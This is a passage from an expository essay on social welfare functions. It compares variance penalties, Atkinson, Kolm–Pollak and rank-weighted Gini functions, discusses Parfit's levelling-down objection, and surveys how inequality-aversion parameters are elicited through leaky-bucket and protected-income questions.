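Subtracting *k* standard deviations from the average violates the Pareto principle in larger groups, because a person's weight is negative if he or she is more than 1/*k* standard deviations above the average. In a group of *n* people, one person can be at most √(*n* − 1) standard deviations above the average, which happens when all the others are equal. The Pareto principle is therefore safe for every possible distribution only if *k* is less than 1/√(*n* − 1). When *k* is one half, that means fewer than five people. Suppose *k* is one half, one person is at 20 and nine are at 5. The average is 6.5, the standard deviation is 4.5,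 and the effective average is 4.25. If the person at 20 rises to 25, the effective average falls to 4.

One solution is to make *k* smaller in larger groups. Sakamoto (2021), in *Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion for Both Relative Inequality*, discusses a function from the economist Kevin Roberts that in effect sets *k* at 1/√n. This function always satisfies the Pareto principle, but it gives inequality little weight in a large population. With 10,000 people, half at 0 and half at 20, the average is 10 and the penalty is only 0.1. Sakamoto also points out that the function fails even a weaker kind of separability, which lets us ignore unaffected people only if their rank also stays the same.

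Being independent of the unit also has a drawback. If a standard-deviation penalty ranks incomes of $1, $5 and $10 above incomes of $2, $3 and $5, it must give the same ranking when every income is a hundred times larger. Sakamoto sees little ethical basis for that. Converting dollars to yen should not change a ranking, but a hundredfold rise in what people can buy might, and the penalty treats both changes the same way.

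A penalty for spread can also give too little weight to harm to a single person. Suppose 1,000 people are at 10, and a policy would raise 999 of them to 10.5 and lower the other to 0. The effective average rises from 10 to about 10.3, because one person in a thousand adds little to the standard deviation. Rescher thought it wrong to inflict terrible suffering on one person for the sake of tiny benefits to many, and proposed a "utility floor" below which nobody should be pushed. A designer who shares that concern would have to add the floor separately.

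### The levelling-down objection

Some philosophers think the problem does not depend on the particular formula. In *Equality and Priority*, Parfit (1997) imagines a natural disaster in which the better-off people lose all their extra resources and end up as badly off as everyone else. If inequality is bad in itself, this must be in one way a change for the better, though it helps nobody. Blinding everyone who can see would also be in one way an improvement, even if it did nothing for the blind. Parfit calls the appeal to such cases the levelling-down objection. Egalitarians cannot answer it by saying that they would never do such a thing, because the objection is that there would be *nothing* good about it.

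So there are two claims to keep apart. One is that levelling down makes an outcome better in one respect, and the other is that it can make the outcome better overall. Parfit calls people who accept the second claim Strong egalitarians. Moderate egalitarians accept only the first, and think that when a move to inequality is worse for nobody, the benefits always outweigh the loss of equality. Parfit shows that the moderate view is not trivial with three outcomes:

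- everyone at 100
- half at 100 and half at 200
- half at 70 and half at 200

A Moderate must rank the second above the first but may rank the third below it, despite its much higher total.

A variance penalty with λ = 0.01 gives these results, with scores of 100, 125 and 92.75. But in the second outcome, the better-off half are already at the limit of 50 above the average. Raising them to 210 lowers the score to 124.75, which no Moderate could accept. The same λ can therefore fit a moderate view over one range of wellbeing and imply the strong view just beyond it.

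Parfit's example of a divided world supports some departure from the utilitarian sum, but it doesn't show that equality itself is valuable. The two halves of this world don't know of each other's existence. Half of its people are at 100 and half at 200, and the alternative is that everyone is at 145. Someone may think the alternative better although its average is lower. (Subtracting λ times the variance from the average gives the same ranking if λ is more than 0.002.) The inequality can't be causing envy or domination, because the two halves have no contact, so an egalitarian would say that it is bad in itself. But a prioritarian can also prefer the alternative, by giving more weight to a gain of 45 from a low level than to a loss of 55 from a high one.

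Temkin defends the egalitarian answer by attacking an assumption behind the objection, that an outcome can be worse in some respect only if it is in some respect worse for somebody. He calls this assumption "the Slogan". One of his two main counterexamples comes from Parfit's earlier work. A policy of living for today may leave a worse future than a more careful policy would, but if the two policies lead to different people being born, the careless one may be worse for nobody. The other counterexample is about desert. Suppose saints fare equally well in two outcomes, but in one of them sinners fare even better than the saints. That outcome is worse for nobody, yet many people would think it less just. Clayton and Williams, in *Some Questions for Egalitarians*, conclude that if Temkin is right, critics must either drop the levelling-down objection or give up other beliefs they typically hold,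 such as that people should be punished as they deserve.

Temkin thinks that once we reject the Slogan, the objection is little more than an insistent denial that equality matters. He agrees that a world in which only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world in which everyone is, and that it would still be wrong to blind everyone. He writes, "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some." He adds that pursuing any other ideal alone, such as freedom or utility, would also have terrible implications.

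The counterexamples are a good reason to doubt the Slogan, but they don't refute the levelling-down objection. Parfit also doubts the general claim that nothing can be bad if it is bad for nobody, and thinks it less plausible than the objection. Someone can believe that undeserved success makes an outcome worse and still see nothing good in a disaster that only makes some people worse off. Parfit concludes that the objection has "great force" but is not decisive.

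In *Lessons from economics*, Broome argues that the levelling-down objection fails for a different reason. Anyone who values equality, including a prioritarian, uses a function that we can split into total wellbeing and a penalty for inequality. One prioritarian function is the sum of the square roots of people's wellbeing. If two people have wellbeing of 16 and 4, the sum is 6, the same as if each had 9. Their average wellbeing is 10, so the penalty for inequality is 1 unit per person. If we lower the first person to 4, the average falls to 4 and the penalty falls to 0. Levelling down therefore improves the outcome in one respect for the prioritarian too, as the objection says it does for egalitarians, although the outcome is much worse overall.

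Parfit would reply that prioritarians don't value this reduction in inequality for its own sake. Broome sees no real difference, because the penalty is a mathematically necessary part of the function. Broome also gives an egalitarian function to which the levelling-down objection seems not to apply. It multiplies people's wellbeing together in pairs and adds up the products. When everyone's wellbeing is positive, the result is not separable, but it rises whenever someone gains, and levelling down raises none of its terms. This conflicts with the common view, set out in Brown's *Giving Up Levelling Down* (2003), that egalitarians cannot deny that levelling down may be better in at least one respect.

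Broome's argument implies that a formula alone can't show whether the objection applies, because different reasons can support the same ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia similarly says that the objection is about those reasons and not about the final ranking. For the variance penalty, though, the final ranking is the problem. At λ = 0.1, it counts lowering the first child from 20 to 15 while the second stays at 5 as an improvement *overall*. Neither Temkin nor Broome defends that. Temkin claims only that equality has some value, and Broome considers only theories on which a gain to one person, with nobody else affected, makes the outcome better.

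### Keeping the penalty within bounds

A designer who wants to keep the variance penalty can ensure that no gain lowers the score by capping λ according to the range of wellbeing. If everyone's level must lie between 0 and M, nobody can be as much as M above the average, so a λ of no more than 1/(2M) is enough. On a scale from 0 to 25, the cap is 0.02. The variance is at most M²/4, when half the people are at each end, so with this cap the penalty cannot exceed an eighth of the range. That may be too weak for someone who cares a lot about inequality.

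In the parents' case there are only two people, so neither can be more than half the range above the average, and the cap rises to 1/M, or 0.04 on the scale from 0 to 25. But the city is better only if λ is above 0.051, so parents who use a variance penalty and insist on the Pareto principle over the whole scale have to choose the suburb. If they consider only levels from 9 to 25, the lowest and highest in their two options, the cap rises to 0.0625 and they can choose the city. The penalty could then violate the Pareto principle again if a later option falls outside that range.

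If λ stays high, discarding any option that is worse for someone and better for nobody prevents the most obvious mistakes, but it does not produce a consistent ranking. At λ = 0.1, (20, 5) scores 6.875, (6.5, 6.5) scores 6.5 and (22, 5) scores 6.275, so the first beats the second and the second beats the third. But the third beats the first, because one person gains and nobody loses. Which option is chosen then depends on which others are available.

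The alternative is to change the form of the function by subtracting a fraction *k* of the average shortfall, where each person's shortfall is how far he or she is below the average, or 0 for anyone above it. The weight on someone above the average is then 1/n times (1 − *k* × the share of people below the average), which stays positive for any *k* up to 1, however large the group. In the group with one person at 20 and nine at 5, the score is 5.825 when *k* is one half, and it rises to 6.1 when the person at 20 goes up to 25. But a transfer between two people who both stay below the average doesn't change the score, so this function satisfies only the weaker version of the transfer principle. It also isn't separable, since it still compares people with an average that depends on everyone.

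Some welfare functions value each person's wellbeing separately, with further gains counting for less, and add up the results without using an average. Any gain then raises the total, and people unaffected by a choice don't affect the comparison. When the gaps between people are small, a variance penalty closely approximates several of these functions, which is the best argument for using it as a shortcut.

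## Giving more weight to the worse off: Atkinson, Kolm–Pollak and rank-based functions

A welfare function can favour worse-off people without ever penalising a gain. One way is to add up scores that rise more and more slowly with each person's wellbeing, such as square roots. The sum of square roots makes wellbeing levels of 16 and 4 as good as 9 each, although the average of 16 and 4 is 10.

Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, called this level the "equally distributed equivalent". It has the same unit as wellbeing, so we can use it to compare functions whose raw totals can't be compared directly. Average wellbeing minus the equivalent is the most wellbeing per person that could be lost in reaching full equality without lowering the function's value.

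### Inequality as a kind of risk

Atkinson took the idea from the study of risk. Suppose a coin toss pays 16 on heads and 4 on tails. A cautious person would swap it for a certain payment of less than the average of 10. Economists call the lowest payment the person would accept the certainty equivalent. If instead one person has 16 and another has 4, the same calculation gives the equally distributed equivalent.

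Gajdos and Weymark (2012), in *Introduction to inequality and risk*, trace the link between inequality and risk to the September 1970 issue of the *Journal of Economic Theory*, which contained both Atkinson's paper and one on risk by Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz. The results compare two distributions with the same average. If transfers from richer to poorer people can turn the second distribution into the first, then every inequality-averse function that adds up separate scores ranks the first at least as high. Every poorest fraction of the population, such as the poorest tenth or the poorest half, also has at least as large a share of the total in the first. Each of these three conditions implies the other two.

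The functions can rank two distributions differently when neither passes this test. For example, the lists (10, 10, 4) and (14, 5, 5) both add up to 24. The poorest person has more in the second list, but the poorest two together have more in the first. The Atkinson function, whose parameter η (eta) sets the inequality aversion, ranks the first list higher when η is 1, 2 or 3 and the second higher when η is 4. Atkinson found that the ranking of countries by inequality also depended heavily on η.

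We cannot use the parallel with risk to determine how averse to inequality a society should be. Gajdos and Weymark note that the planner's scoring function "need not be anyone's actual utility function". The two cases also differ morally, because a gambler bears their own losses, while an unequal policy can impose losses on one person for another's gain.

Atkinson also used the equivalent to measure inequality. The Atkinson index is 1 minus the equivalent divided by the average. If the equivalent of (16, 4) is 8, the index is 0.2, so a fifth of the total could disappear without making the outcome worse if the two people shared the rest equally. *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) says the great value of this approach is that its value judgements are explicit. Someone who disagrees with an index of 0.2 can point to the η that produced it.

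### Ratios: the Atkinson function

The Atkinson function adds up y^(1−η)/(1−η) across people, where y is a person's level. When η is 1, it adds up ln y instead. The sum of square roots gives the same ranking as η = 0.5. To find the equivalent, we raise each level to the power 1 − η, take the average, and raise the result to the power 1/(1 − η). When η is 1, we use the geometric mean. For (16, 4), the equivalent is 10 at η = 0, where the function is utilitarian, 8 at η = 1 and 6.4 at η = 2. As η grows without limit, the equivalent approaches 4, the level of the worse-off person. Computer scientists often call this equivalent a power mean and write *p* or *q* for 1 − η, so *p* = −1 means η = 2.

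A small gain to a person at level y has weight y^(−η). In (16, 4), the person at 4 has 4 times the weight of the person at 16 when η is 1, and 16 times when η is 2. Their relative weight depends only on the ratio of their levels, so it would be the same in (1,600, 400).

Suppose a welfare function satisfies the Pareto principle, the stricter transfer principle and separability, treats everyone alike, and never changes its ranking abruptly when levels change slightly. With at least three people, it must apply the same curve to everyone's level and add up the results, and the curve must always rise but get flatter. If multiplying everyone's level by the same positive number also never changes the ranking, the relative weight of two people must depend only on the ratio of their levels. Among these functions, only the Atkinson function, with weights of the form y^(−η), has this property. Cousins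 (2024), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, credits the underlying axioms to the economists Gérard Debreu and Terence Gorman.

### Gaps: the Kolm–Pollak function

We could instead require that *adding* the same number to everyone's level never changes the ranking. The relative weights on two people must then depend on the gap between their levels. The result is the Kolm–Pollak function, which adds up −e^(−αy) across people, where y is a person's wellbeing and α (alpha) sets the inequality aversion. The weight on a person's next gain is proportional to e^(−αy), so when α is 0.1, the weight falls by nearly 10% with each extra unit of wellbeing.

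The equivalent is −(1/α) times the natural logarithm of the average of e^(−αy). With α = 0.1, it is about 8.3 for (16, 4), and the person at 4 has 3.3 times the weight of the person at 16. That is close to the Atkinson result for η = 1, but the two functions diverge when we change both people's levels:

| Levels | Average | Atkinson equivalent (η = 1) | Kolm–Pollak equivalent (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
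| 16 and 4 | 10 | 8 | 8.3 |
| 32 and 8 (both doubled) | 20 | 16 | 14.1 |
| 36 and 24 (both raised by 20) | 30 | 29.4 | 28.3 |

After the doubling, the amount given up is still a fifth of the average under the Atkinson function, but it rises from 1.7 to 5.9 units under the Kolm–Pollak function. After the equal addition, it is still 1.7 units under the Kolm–Pollak function, but it falls from 2 to 0.6 under the Atkinson function. Kolm called the ratio view of inequality "rightist" and the gap view "leftist", and proposed "centrist" measures between them. According to *Linear Inequality Concepts and Social Welfare*, most researchers seem to hold the ratio view.

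Kolm–Pollak weights depend on the absolute gap between people, so they can become extreme when levels vary widely. With α = 0.1, someone at 100 has about 22,000 times the weight of someone at 200, and the function behaves almost like maximin. The Atkinson function with η = 1 gives the person at 100 only twice the weight of the person at 200.

### Zero, negative levels and burdens

The Atkinson function works poorly for levels of zero or below. When η is 1 or more, one person at 0 brings the equivalent down to 0, however well off everyone else is. The lists (16, 0), (1,000, 0) and (0, 0) therefore tie, which violates the Pareto principle. When η is between 0 and 1, the function gives these lists different values, but the weight on a gain still grows without limit as its recipient's level approaches 0.

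Negative levels cause worse problems for the Atkinson function. They have no real square root or logarithm, so the function has no value at η = 0.5 or η = 1. At η = 2, each person contributes −1/y, so someone at −4 adds 0.25 to the total while someone at 4 subtracts 0.25. At η = 3, people at −4 and 4 count the same. An analyst could add a constant to everyone's level to make them all positive, but that can reverse the ranking, as it did for the city and the suburb. The Kolm–Pollak function works with negative levels without an added constant. If both people in (16, 4) lose 6 units, they are at (10, −2), and the equivalent also falls by 6, to 2.3.

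The Atkinson function is sensitive to measurement error when someone's level is just above zero. With η = 1, the equivalent of the measured levels (16, 0.01) is 0.4. If the second person's true level is 0.11, the true equivalent is 1.3. Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh (2026), in *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation*, prove that the error in the Kolm–Pollak equivalent is never larger than the largest error in anyone's level. For the Atkinson equivalent, they guarantee only that the error is no larger than the largest individual error multiplied by the ratio of the highest possible level to the lowest.

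Planners often measure burdens, such as the distance to a supermarket, where a higher number is worse. If one resident lives 16 kilometres away and another lives 4, the Atkinson formula with η = 1 gives an equivalent distance of 8 kilometres. That is shorter than the average of 10, so the formula treats unequal distances as an advantage. A planner could instead measure closeness by subtracting each distance from a fixed number, but the result depends on the number chosen. Subtracting from 20 gives an equivalent distance of 12 kilometres, while subtracting from 100 gives 10.2.

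Horton, Logan and colleagues (2024), in *A Scalable Optimization Approach for Equitable Facility Location*, want a measure to rank distributions the same way whether we count a burden or the corresponding benefit. They call this the mirror property, and it is part of why they recommend the Kolm–Pollak equivalent. We can turn distances into benefits by subtracting them from a fixed number. With α = 0.1, the equivalent distance is 11.7 kilometres whichever number we choose. We can also calculate it directly from the distances by reversing the sign of α.

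### When a variance penalty is close enough

When people's levels are close together, both functions reduce to the average minus a multiple of the variance. To see why, let μ be the average, *d* a person's distance from it, and *g* the curve that turns levels into scores. When *d* is small,

g(μ + d) ≈ g(μ) + g′(μ)d + ½g″(μ)d²

where g′ is the slope of the curve and g″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Across the population, *d* averages zero and *d*² averages the variance, so the average score is about g(μ) + ½g″(μ) × variance. The equivalent, *e*, has the same score. Since *e* is close to μ, its score is also about g(μ) + g′(μ)(e − μ). These two expressions are equal when

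e ≈ μ + ½ × [g″(μ)/g′(μ)] × variance

For the Atkinson function, g″(μ)/g′(μ) is −η/μ, and for the Kolm–Pollak function it is −α. Therefore:

- Atkinson equivalent ≈ average − (η/2) × variance/average
- Kolm–Pollak equivalent ≈ average − (α/2) × variance

For (11, 9), with η = 1 or α = 0.1, both approximations are accurate to within a thousandth of a unit. For (16, 4), with the same parameters, both give 8.2, while the true values are 8 and 8.3 respectively. The approximations can be very inaccurate when inequality aversion is stronger. At η = 5, the Atkinson approximation for (16, 4) is 1, which is below both people's levels, while the true equivalent is about 4.75.

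The approximation can also give an accurate score while weighting people's gains inaccurately. At η = 2, it gives exactly the right score for (16, 4), 6.4, and corresponds to a variance penalty with λ = 0.1. But if we keep that λ and the first person rises to 17, the penalised score falls to 6.275, while the Atkinson equivalent rises to 6.48. With a variance penalty, further gains to a person lower the score once that person is more than 1/(2λ) above the average. This distance is 1/α if we choose λ to match the Kolm–Pollak function, and the average divided by η if we choose it to match the Atkinson function. In the Atkinson case with η = 2, gains to anyone with more than one and a half times the average therefore lower the score.

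A variance penalty is therefore a reasonable approximation when everyone is well within these limits. To match the Atkinson function, the average must also be similar in all the options, because the right λ is η/(2 × average). Similar wellbeing scores within a group may meet these conditions, but incomes across a whole country will not.

However well λ is chosen, the penalty does not depend on where in the distribution the gaps lie. The lists (10, 9, 2) and (12, 5, 4) have the same average and the same variance, so they tie for every λ. The Atkinson function with η = 1 ranks the second higher, with an equivalent of 6.2 against 5.6, because its worst-off person is at 4 instead of 2. The Kolm–Pollak function with α = 0.1 also ranks the second higher, by a smaller margin.

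### Weights that depend on rank

We can also give worse-off people more weight based on their rank alone. In the generalised Gini functions, which John Weymark introduced in 1981, we rank people from worst off to best off, multiply each person's level by a weight that never increases as we move towards the best off, and add the results. If the weights sum to 1, the total is already the equally distributed equivalent.

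The best-known of these functions weights people's levels in proportion to the odd numbers. In a group of *n* people, the best-off person has a weight of 1/n², the next 3/n², and so on down to the worst off, who has (2n − 1)/n². For (16, 4), this gives a quarter of 16 plus three quarters of 4, or 7. The result equals the average, 10, times 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality, which here is 0.3. *Evaluating the Impact of Regulatory Policies on Social Welfare in Difference-in-Difference Settings* (2023) uses this relationship to divide a policy's effect into a change in the average and a change in inequality. More intuitively, 7 is also the average we would get if we repeatedly drew two people at random, allowing the same person twice, and recorded the lower of their levels.

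These weights do not depend on the size of the gap, so the worse-off person has three times the weight of the other in both (16, 4) and (10.1, 9.9). At (10.1, 9.9), the Gini equivalent is 0.05 units below the mean, a loss a hundred times as large as under the Atkinson function with η = 1. No variance penalty can approximate this, because the variance shrinks much faster than the gap. At (16, 4), the Atkinson function with η = 1 gives the worse-off person four times the weight of the other, yet it has the higher equivalent, 8 against 7. This is because its weights converge as the gap closes, while the Gini weights stay at 3 to 1 until the two people are equal.

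A rank-weighted function satisfies the Pareto principle as long as all its weights are positive. When someone gains, the score rises by the gain times that person's weight until they overtake someone, after which the rest of the gain gets a lower but still positive weight. Generalised Gini functions also work with negative levels, and adding the same amount to everyone's level or changing the unit for everyone does not alter how they rank distributions.

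Rank-based functions are not fully separable, because someone unaffected by a choice still has a rank and can change the weights of others. In the parents' choice, a grandmother at 5 takes the lowest rank from the second child, and we saw that this can reverse the ranking of the options. But it makes no difference whether she is at 50 or 500, because both children are below her either way. We can ignore unaffected people if their ranks are the same in both options.

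Rank-based functions often agree with functions that add up a separate score for each person. *Optimizing generalized Gini indices for fairness in rankings* (2022) describes every generalised Gini function as a weighted sum of running totals that start with the worst-off person. For (16, 4), the running totals are 4 and 20, and half of the first plus a quarter of the second is 7. So if every running total is at least as high in one distribution as in another, every function in this family ranks the first distribution at least as high. Gajdos and Weymark explain that the same is true of functions that add up scores on a rising, flattening curve.

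Maximin puts all the weight on the lowest rank. It scores both (16, 4) and (20, 4) as 4, so it does not count the first person's gain as an improvement. Leximin does, because it breaks the tie by comparing the next rank up. Leximin is separable, because removing a person who has the same level in two lists does not change which list is higher at the first rank where the lists differ.

Leximin has no equally distributed equivalent, though. It ranks (16, 4) above (4, 4) but below any equal distribution with more than 4 each. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, report the common criticism that maximin and leximin give absolute priority to the slightest gain of the worst-off person. Under both rules, it would be an improvement if a million people fell from 100 to 5 so that one person could rise from 4 to 4.01.

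The functions compare as follows, with the parents' two options in the last columns:

| Function | Equivalent of (16, 4) | Weight at 4 relative to weight at 16 | City (20, 10) | Suburb (25, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 10 | 1 | 15 | 17 |
| Kolm–Pollak, α = 0.1 | 8.3 | 3.3 | 13.8 | 14.1 |
| Atkinson, η = 1 | 8 | 4 | 14.1 | 15 |
| Average × (1 − Gini) | 7 | 3 | 12.5 | 13 |
| Atkinson, η = 2 | 6.4 | 16 | 13.3 | 13.2 |
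| Maximin | 4 | Only the person at 4 counts | 10 | 9 |

### The worst case over a set of weights

Cousins derives the range of welfare functions from utilitarian to maximin in another way, using a game inspired by John Rawls's "original position", in which people choose how to organise society without knowing who they will be. One player, the Dæmon, creates a world. The other, the Angel, decides who the Dæmon becomes in it, and always picks the worst-off person. The Dæmon's best strategy is therefore maximin.

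Cousins then weakens the Angel, who now has to choose from a limited set of lotteries over people. The Dæmon's expected wellbeing is a weighted average of everyone's levels, with the chances as weights, and the Angel picks the lottery that makes this average lowest. For (16, 4), the results are:

| Lotteries available to the Angel | Dæmon's expected wellbeing | Welfare function |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances only | 10 | Utilitarian |
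| Any that give each person at least a quarter | 7 | Half the average plus half the lowest level |
| Any | 4 | Maximin |

More generally, if each of *n* people must have a chance of at least (1 − c)/n, the score is (1 − c) times the average plus *c* times the lowest level. Raising *c* from 0 to 1 moves the function from utilitarian to maximin. If the Angel instead has a fixed list of chances and decides only who gets which, the Angel gives the largest chance to the worst-off person, the next largest to the second worst off, and so on. This produces a generalised Gini function.

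Robert Nozick criticised Rawls's theory as too averse to risk, and Cousins offers the weaker Angels as a response. But the game does not determine how weak the Angel should be, so a designer who picks the set of lotteries is still choosing a degree of inequality aversion. Cousins points out that axioms about fairness alone also lead to the generalised Gini family, so someone who uses rank weights does not have to justify them by caution.

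### Priority or equality

Separable functions suit prioritarians, who think a person's claim doesn't depend on how well off other people are. Separability also prevents the well-being of people unaffected by a decision from influencing it. Without separability, which of two patients a doctor should treat today could depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt.

An egalitarian can object that separable functions leave out how people stand relative to one another. Suppose a choice puts two people at either (10, 10) or (16, 7) and affects nobody else. If their hundred neighbours are all at 10, only the first option keeps everyone equal. If the neighbours are spread between 1 and 50, the choice makes little difference to overall inequality. A separable function must rank the options the same way in both cases, and the Atkinson function with η = 1 always ranks (16, 7) higher. Temkin (2003)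 argues that prioritarianism is no substitute for egalitarianism.

The World Health Organization commissioned three papers on this disagreement in 2000, which appeared in 2015 as the *Symposium on Equality versus Priority*. In one of them, Fleurbaey (2015) argues that someone can value both equality and separability, so some egalitarians and prioritarians may rank all outcomes the same way for different reasons. For example, using the Atkinson function with η = 1, an egalitarian can score (16, 4) as the average times 1 minus an index of inequality, 10 × (1 − 0.2) = 8. A prioritarian can instead add ln 16 and ln 4, and the two methods will always give the same ranking.

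We can rewrite any Atkinson function in the egalitarian form, but we can't rewrite every egalitarian function as an Atkinson function. The Gini version, 10 × (1 − 0.3) = 7, is not equivalent to any sum of separate scores, because its ranking can depend on people whom the choice does not affect. Fleurbaey's argument therefore applies to egalitarians who accept separability, but not to those who think the hundred neighbours matter.

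Enflo (2022), in *The Equivalence of Egalitarianism and Prioritarianism*, goes further, arguing that egalitarians and prioritarians can always use the same functions. One argument is that preferring the more equal of two otherwise identical distributions amounts to preferring that a fixed benefit go to the worse-off person. Enflo also counts rank-weighted functions as prioritarian, by allowing "worse off" to mean worse off than somebody else. But Parfit's prioritarian, who likens the worse off to people high on a mountain, rejects that comparison with others, so for this kind of prioritarian the choice between separate scores and rank weights still matters.

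Broome argues that the two views can also diverge when chance is involved. Suppose a coin toss would put two people both at 16 or both at 4, while the alternative would put one at 16 and the other at 4 for certain. The expected sum of separate scores is the same either way, but an egalitarian prefers the coin toss because the two people will be equal whatever happens. Fleurbaey has proposed averaging the equivalents of the possible outcomes instead. With η = 1, that gives 10 for the coin toss and 8 for the alternative, so someone who uses the Atkinson function can agree with the egalitarian.

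Combining the two kinds of function gives weight both to people's own levels and to their relative positions. Cousins proposes a family that applies an Atkinson-type power to each level and then applies rank weights. With square roots and the Gini weights, the equivalent of (16, 4) is 6.25, compared with 9 from square roots alone and 7 from rank weights alone. The combined function still satisfies the Pareto principle when all the rank weights are positive, but is no longer separable.

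## Choosing how much inequality aversion to build in

An Atkinson function satisfies the Pareto principle, the transfer principle and separability whether η is 0.1 or 10, so a designer cannot use these principles to choose a value. Few people have a direct opinion about η, so the usual approach is to ask them about a concrete sacrifice and work out which η fits their answer.

### The leaky bucket

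The economist Arthur Okun proposed the best-known question in 1975. One family has an income of $45,000 and four others have $5,000 each. A tax would take $4,000 from the first family and share it among the other four, but some of the money would leak out because the scheme costs money to run and weakens incentives to work. How large a leak is acceptable? Okun's limit was 60%, which would give each poorer family $400 instead of $1,000. In *Lessons from the Old Masters on Assessing Equity and Efficiency*, Gaspar, Mauro and Poghosyan (2017) calculate that this answer implies an η of about 0.43.

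If one person is r times as rich as another, the Atkinson weights make a dollar count r^η times as much when it goes to the poorer person. For small transfers, we can therefore take up to r^η dollars from the richer person to deliver one dollar to the poorer. With η = 3 and a donor who is twice as rich, we can take up to 2³ = 8 dollars to deliver one, so up to 87.5% of the money can be lost in the transfer.

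The rate of eight pounds for one holds only for tiny transfers, because the donor's weight rises as the donor gets poorer and the recipient's falls as the recipient gets richer. Suppose the donor has £40,000, the recipient has £20,000, and we want to give the recipient £5,000. With η = 3, the most we can take from the donor is about £14,400, which is less than three pounds for each pound delivered. A constant rate of eight for one would let us take the donor's entire income.

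People often find it more natural to think in percentages. Fleurbaey and Michel, in *Transfer principles and inequality aversion, with an application to optimal growth* (2001), studied principles under which welfare improves when a richer person loses some percentage of income and a poorer person gains the same percentage, provided the richer person does not end up the poorer one. To satisfy such a principle, η must be at least 2 if the percentages are of initial incomes, and at least 1 if they are of final incomes.

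We can see where the 2 comes from with the same two people. The largest such transfer lowers the £40,000 income by a third and raises the £20,000 income by a third, leaving both people with £26,667. When η is 2, this is exactly as good as the original incomes, and every smaller transfer is an improvement. With a lower η, the largest transfer would make things worse. If the percentages refer to final rather than initial incomes, the donor loses less and the recipient gains more, so a lower η is enough.

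In this example, half of what the donor gives up disappears, which many people might accept. But an η of 2 also allows three quarters of a tiny transfer between the same two people to disappear, which sounds much worse. Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2025) point out in *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* that someone's choice of η may depend on which description they hear.

### When another person's gain has no limit

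Fleurbaey and Zambrano propose a different question. Suppose Ana and Ben have the same income, and Ben's could rise without limit if Ana gave up some of hers. How much may Ana lose? Her income may never fall below a certain level, which they call her protected income.

Suppose Ana and Ben both start at £30,000, and their incomes then change to A and B. When η is 2, each person contributes −1/y to the total, where y is their income, so the outcome is as good as before if 1/A + 1/B = 2/30,000. As B grows, 1/B shrinks towards zero, and the value of A that keeps the total unchanged falls towards £15,000 but never reaches it. For any η above 1, the protected share of Ana's starting income is 2^(1/(1−η)).

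When η is 1 or less, a large enough gain for Ben can justify reducing Ana's income to almost nothing. At η = 1, welfare depends on the product of the two incomes, so Ana's could fall to £300 if Ben's rose to £3 million. At η = 0.5, Ana could lose all her income if Ben's rose to £120,000. Fleurbaey and Zambrano think this consequence is hard to defend, and note that researchers often use values of 0.5 and 1.

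The two questions compare as follows:

| η | Most we can take from someone twice as rich to deliver £1 (tiny transfers) | Share that can leak away | Share of Ana's income that is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | £1.41 | 29% | 0 |
| 1 | £2 | 50% | 0 |
| 1.3 | £2.46 | 59% | 10% |
| 2 | £4 | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | £8 | 87.5% | 71% |
| 4 | £16 | 94% | 79% |

People will probably choose a value near the top of this table if they think about leaks, and one further down if they think about Ana. Okun's answer, an η of 0.43, would make it acceptable to take everything from one of two equally well-off families so that the other could have 3.4 times its original income. But someone who wants Ana to keep at least 90% of her income needs an η of about 7.6, and must then accept taking £190 from one person to give £1 to another who is half as rich.

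Fleurbaey and Zambrano expect their question to produce higher values of η than the leaky-bucket question, partly because people dislike losses. The visible loss in the leaky-bucket question is the wasted money, which counts against helping the poorer person, whereas in theirs it is Ana's sacrifice, which counts against helping the richer one. They have not tested this conjecture in a survey. If they are right, neither question is a neutral measure of people's aversion to inequality, and a designer should check a proposed η against both.

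The protection also gets weaker as more people gain. If two people's incomes can rise without limit, Ana's protected share is 3^(1/(1−η)), or a third when η is 2. If 99 people's incomes can, she keeps 1% when η is 2 and 10% when η is 3. Guaranteeing each person a minimum in a large population therefore requires a separate floor, because no moderate η will provide it.

Under the Kolm–Pollak function, Ana's largest permitted loss is ln 2/α, whatever her income. If a designer sets α so that this loss is £5,000, someone on £40,000 keeps at least £35,000, but someone on £5,000 could lose everything. Fleurbaey and Zambrano consider that a serious disadvantage. They propose another function that protects a larger share of income for people who have less. In one version, with a baseline of £10,000, someone on £40,000 keeps at least half and someone on £14,400 keeps at least £12,000, or 83%. The function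 is undefined for incomes below the baseline, so it suits only populations in which everyone's income is above it.

### What surveys and policies imply

In a Finnish survey, estimates of η depended heavily on the question asked, even with the same respondents. Jukka Pirttilä and Roope Uusitalo asked a random sample of 3,000 adults about a transfer from people earning more than €3,300 a month to people earning less than €800. They split the sample into four groups and gave each a different leak (the share of the money lost in the transfer), from 50% to 98.5%. According to Gaspar and colleagues, fewer than 30% supported the transfer even with the smallest leak, which puts the median η below 0.5. When the same people chose between income distributions, most picked the most equal one, which implies a median η of 3 or more.

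The leaky-bucket half of that survey may be a poor measure of how much leakage respondents would accept. Support hardly fell as the leak grew from half the money to nearly all of it, and more than 20% of respondents still supported the transfer at a leak that only someone with an η of at least 3 should accept. Many may have been answering a simpler question, whether they approved of such transfers at all.

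Jeremiah Hurley and colleagues also asked people to choose between income distributions. Their 2020 study found an average η of 3.27 in a representative sample from Ontario, according to Fleurbaey and Zambrano. Such choices can reflect caution as well as concern for others, since people who imagine living in one of the societies may want to avoid ending up poor. Hurley and colleagues controlled for this caution.

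The average of 2.9 in Venmans and Groom (2021), *Social Discounting, Inequality Aversion, and the Environment*, measures aversion to unequal environmental quality, although Fleurbaey and Zambrano also cite it as if it concerned income. Venmans and Groom recruited 363 students at the University of Mons in Belgium. In one task, a company wanted to close part of a forest to the public, either in a region with 15% forest cover or in one with 10%. The students compared closing an area the size of ten football pitches in the greener region with closing smaller areas in the other. An η of 2.9 means that losing about three pitches in the less green region is as bad as losing ten in the greener one.

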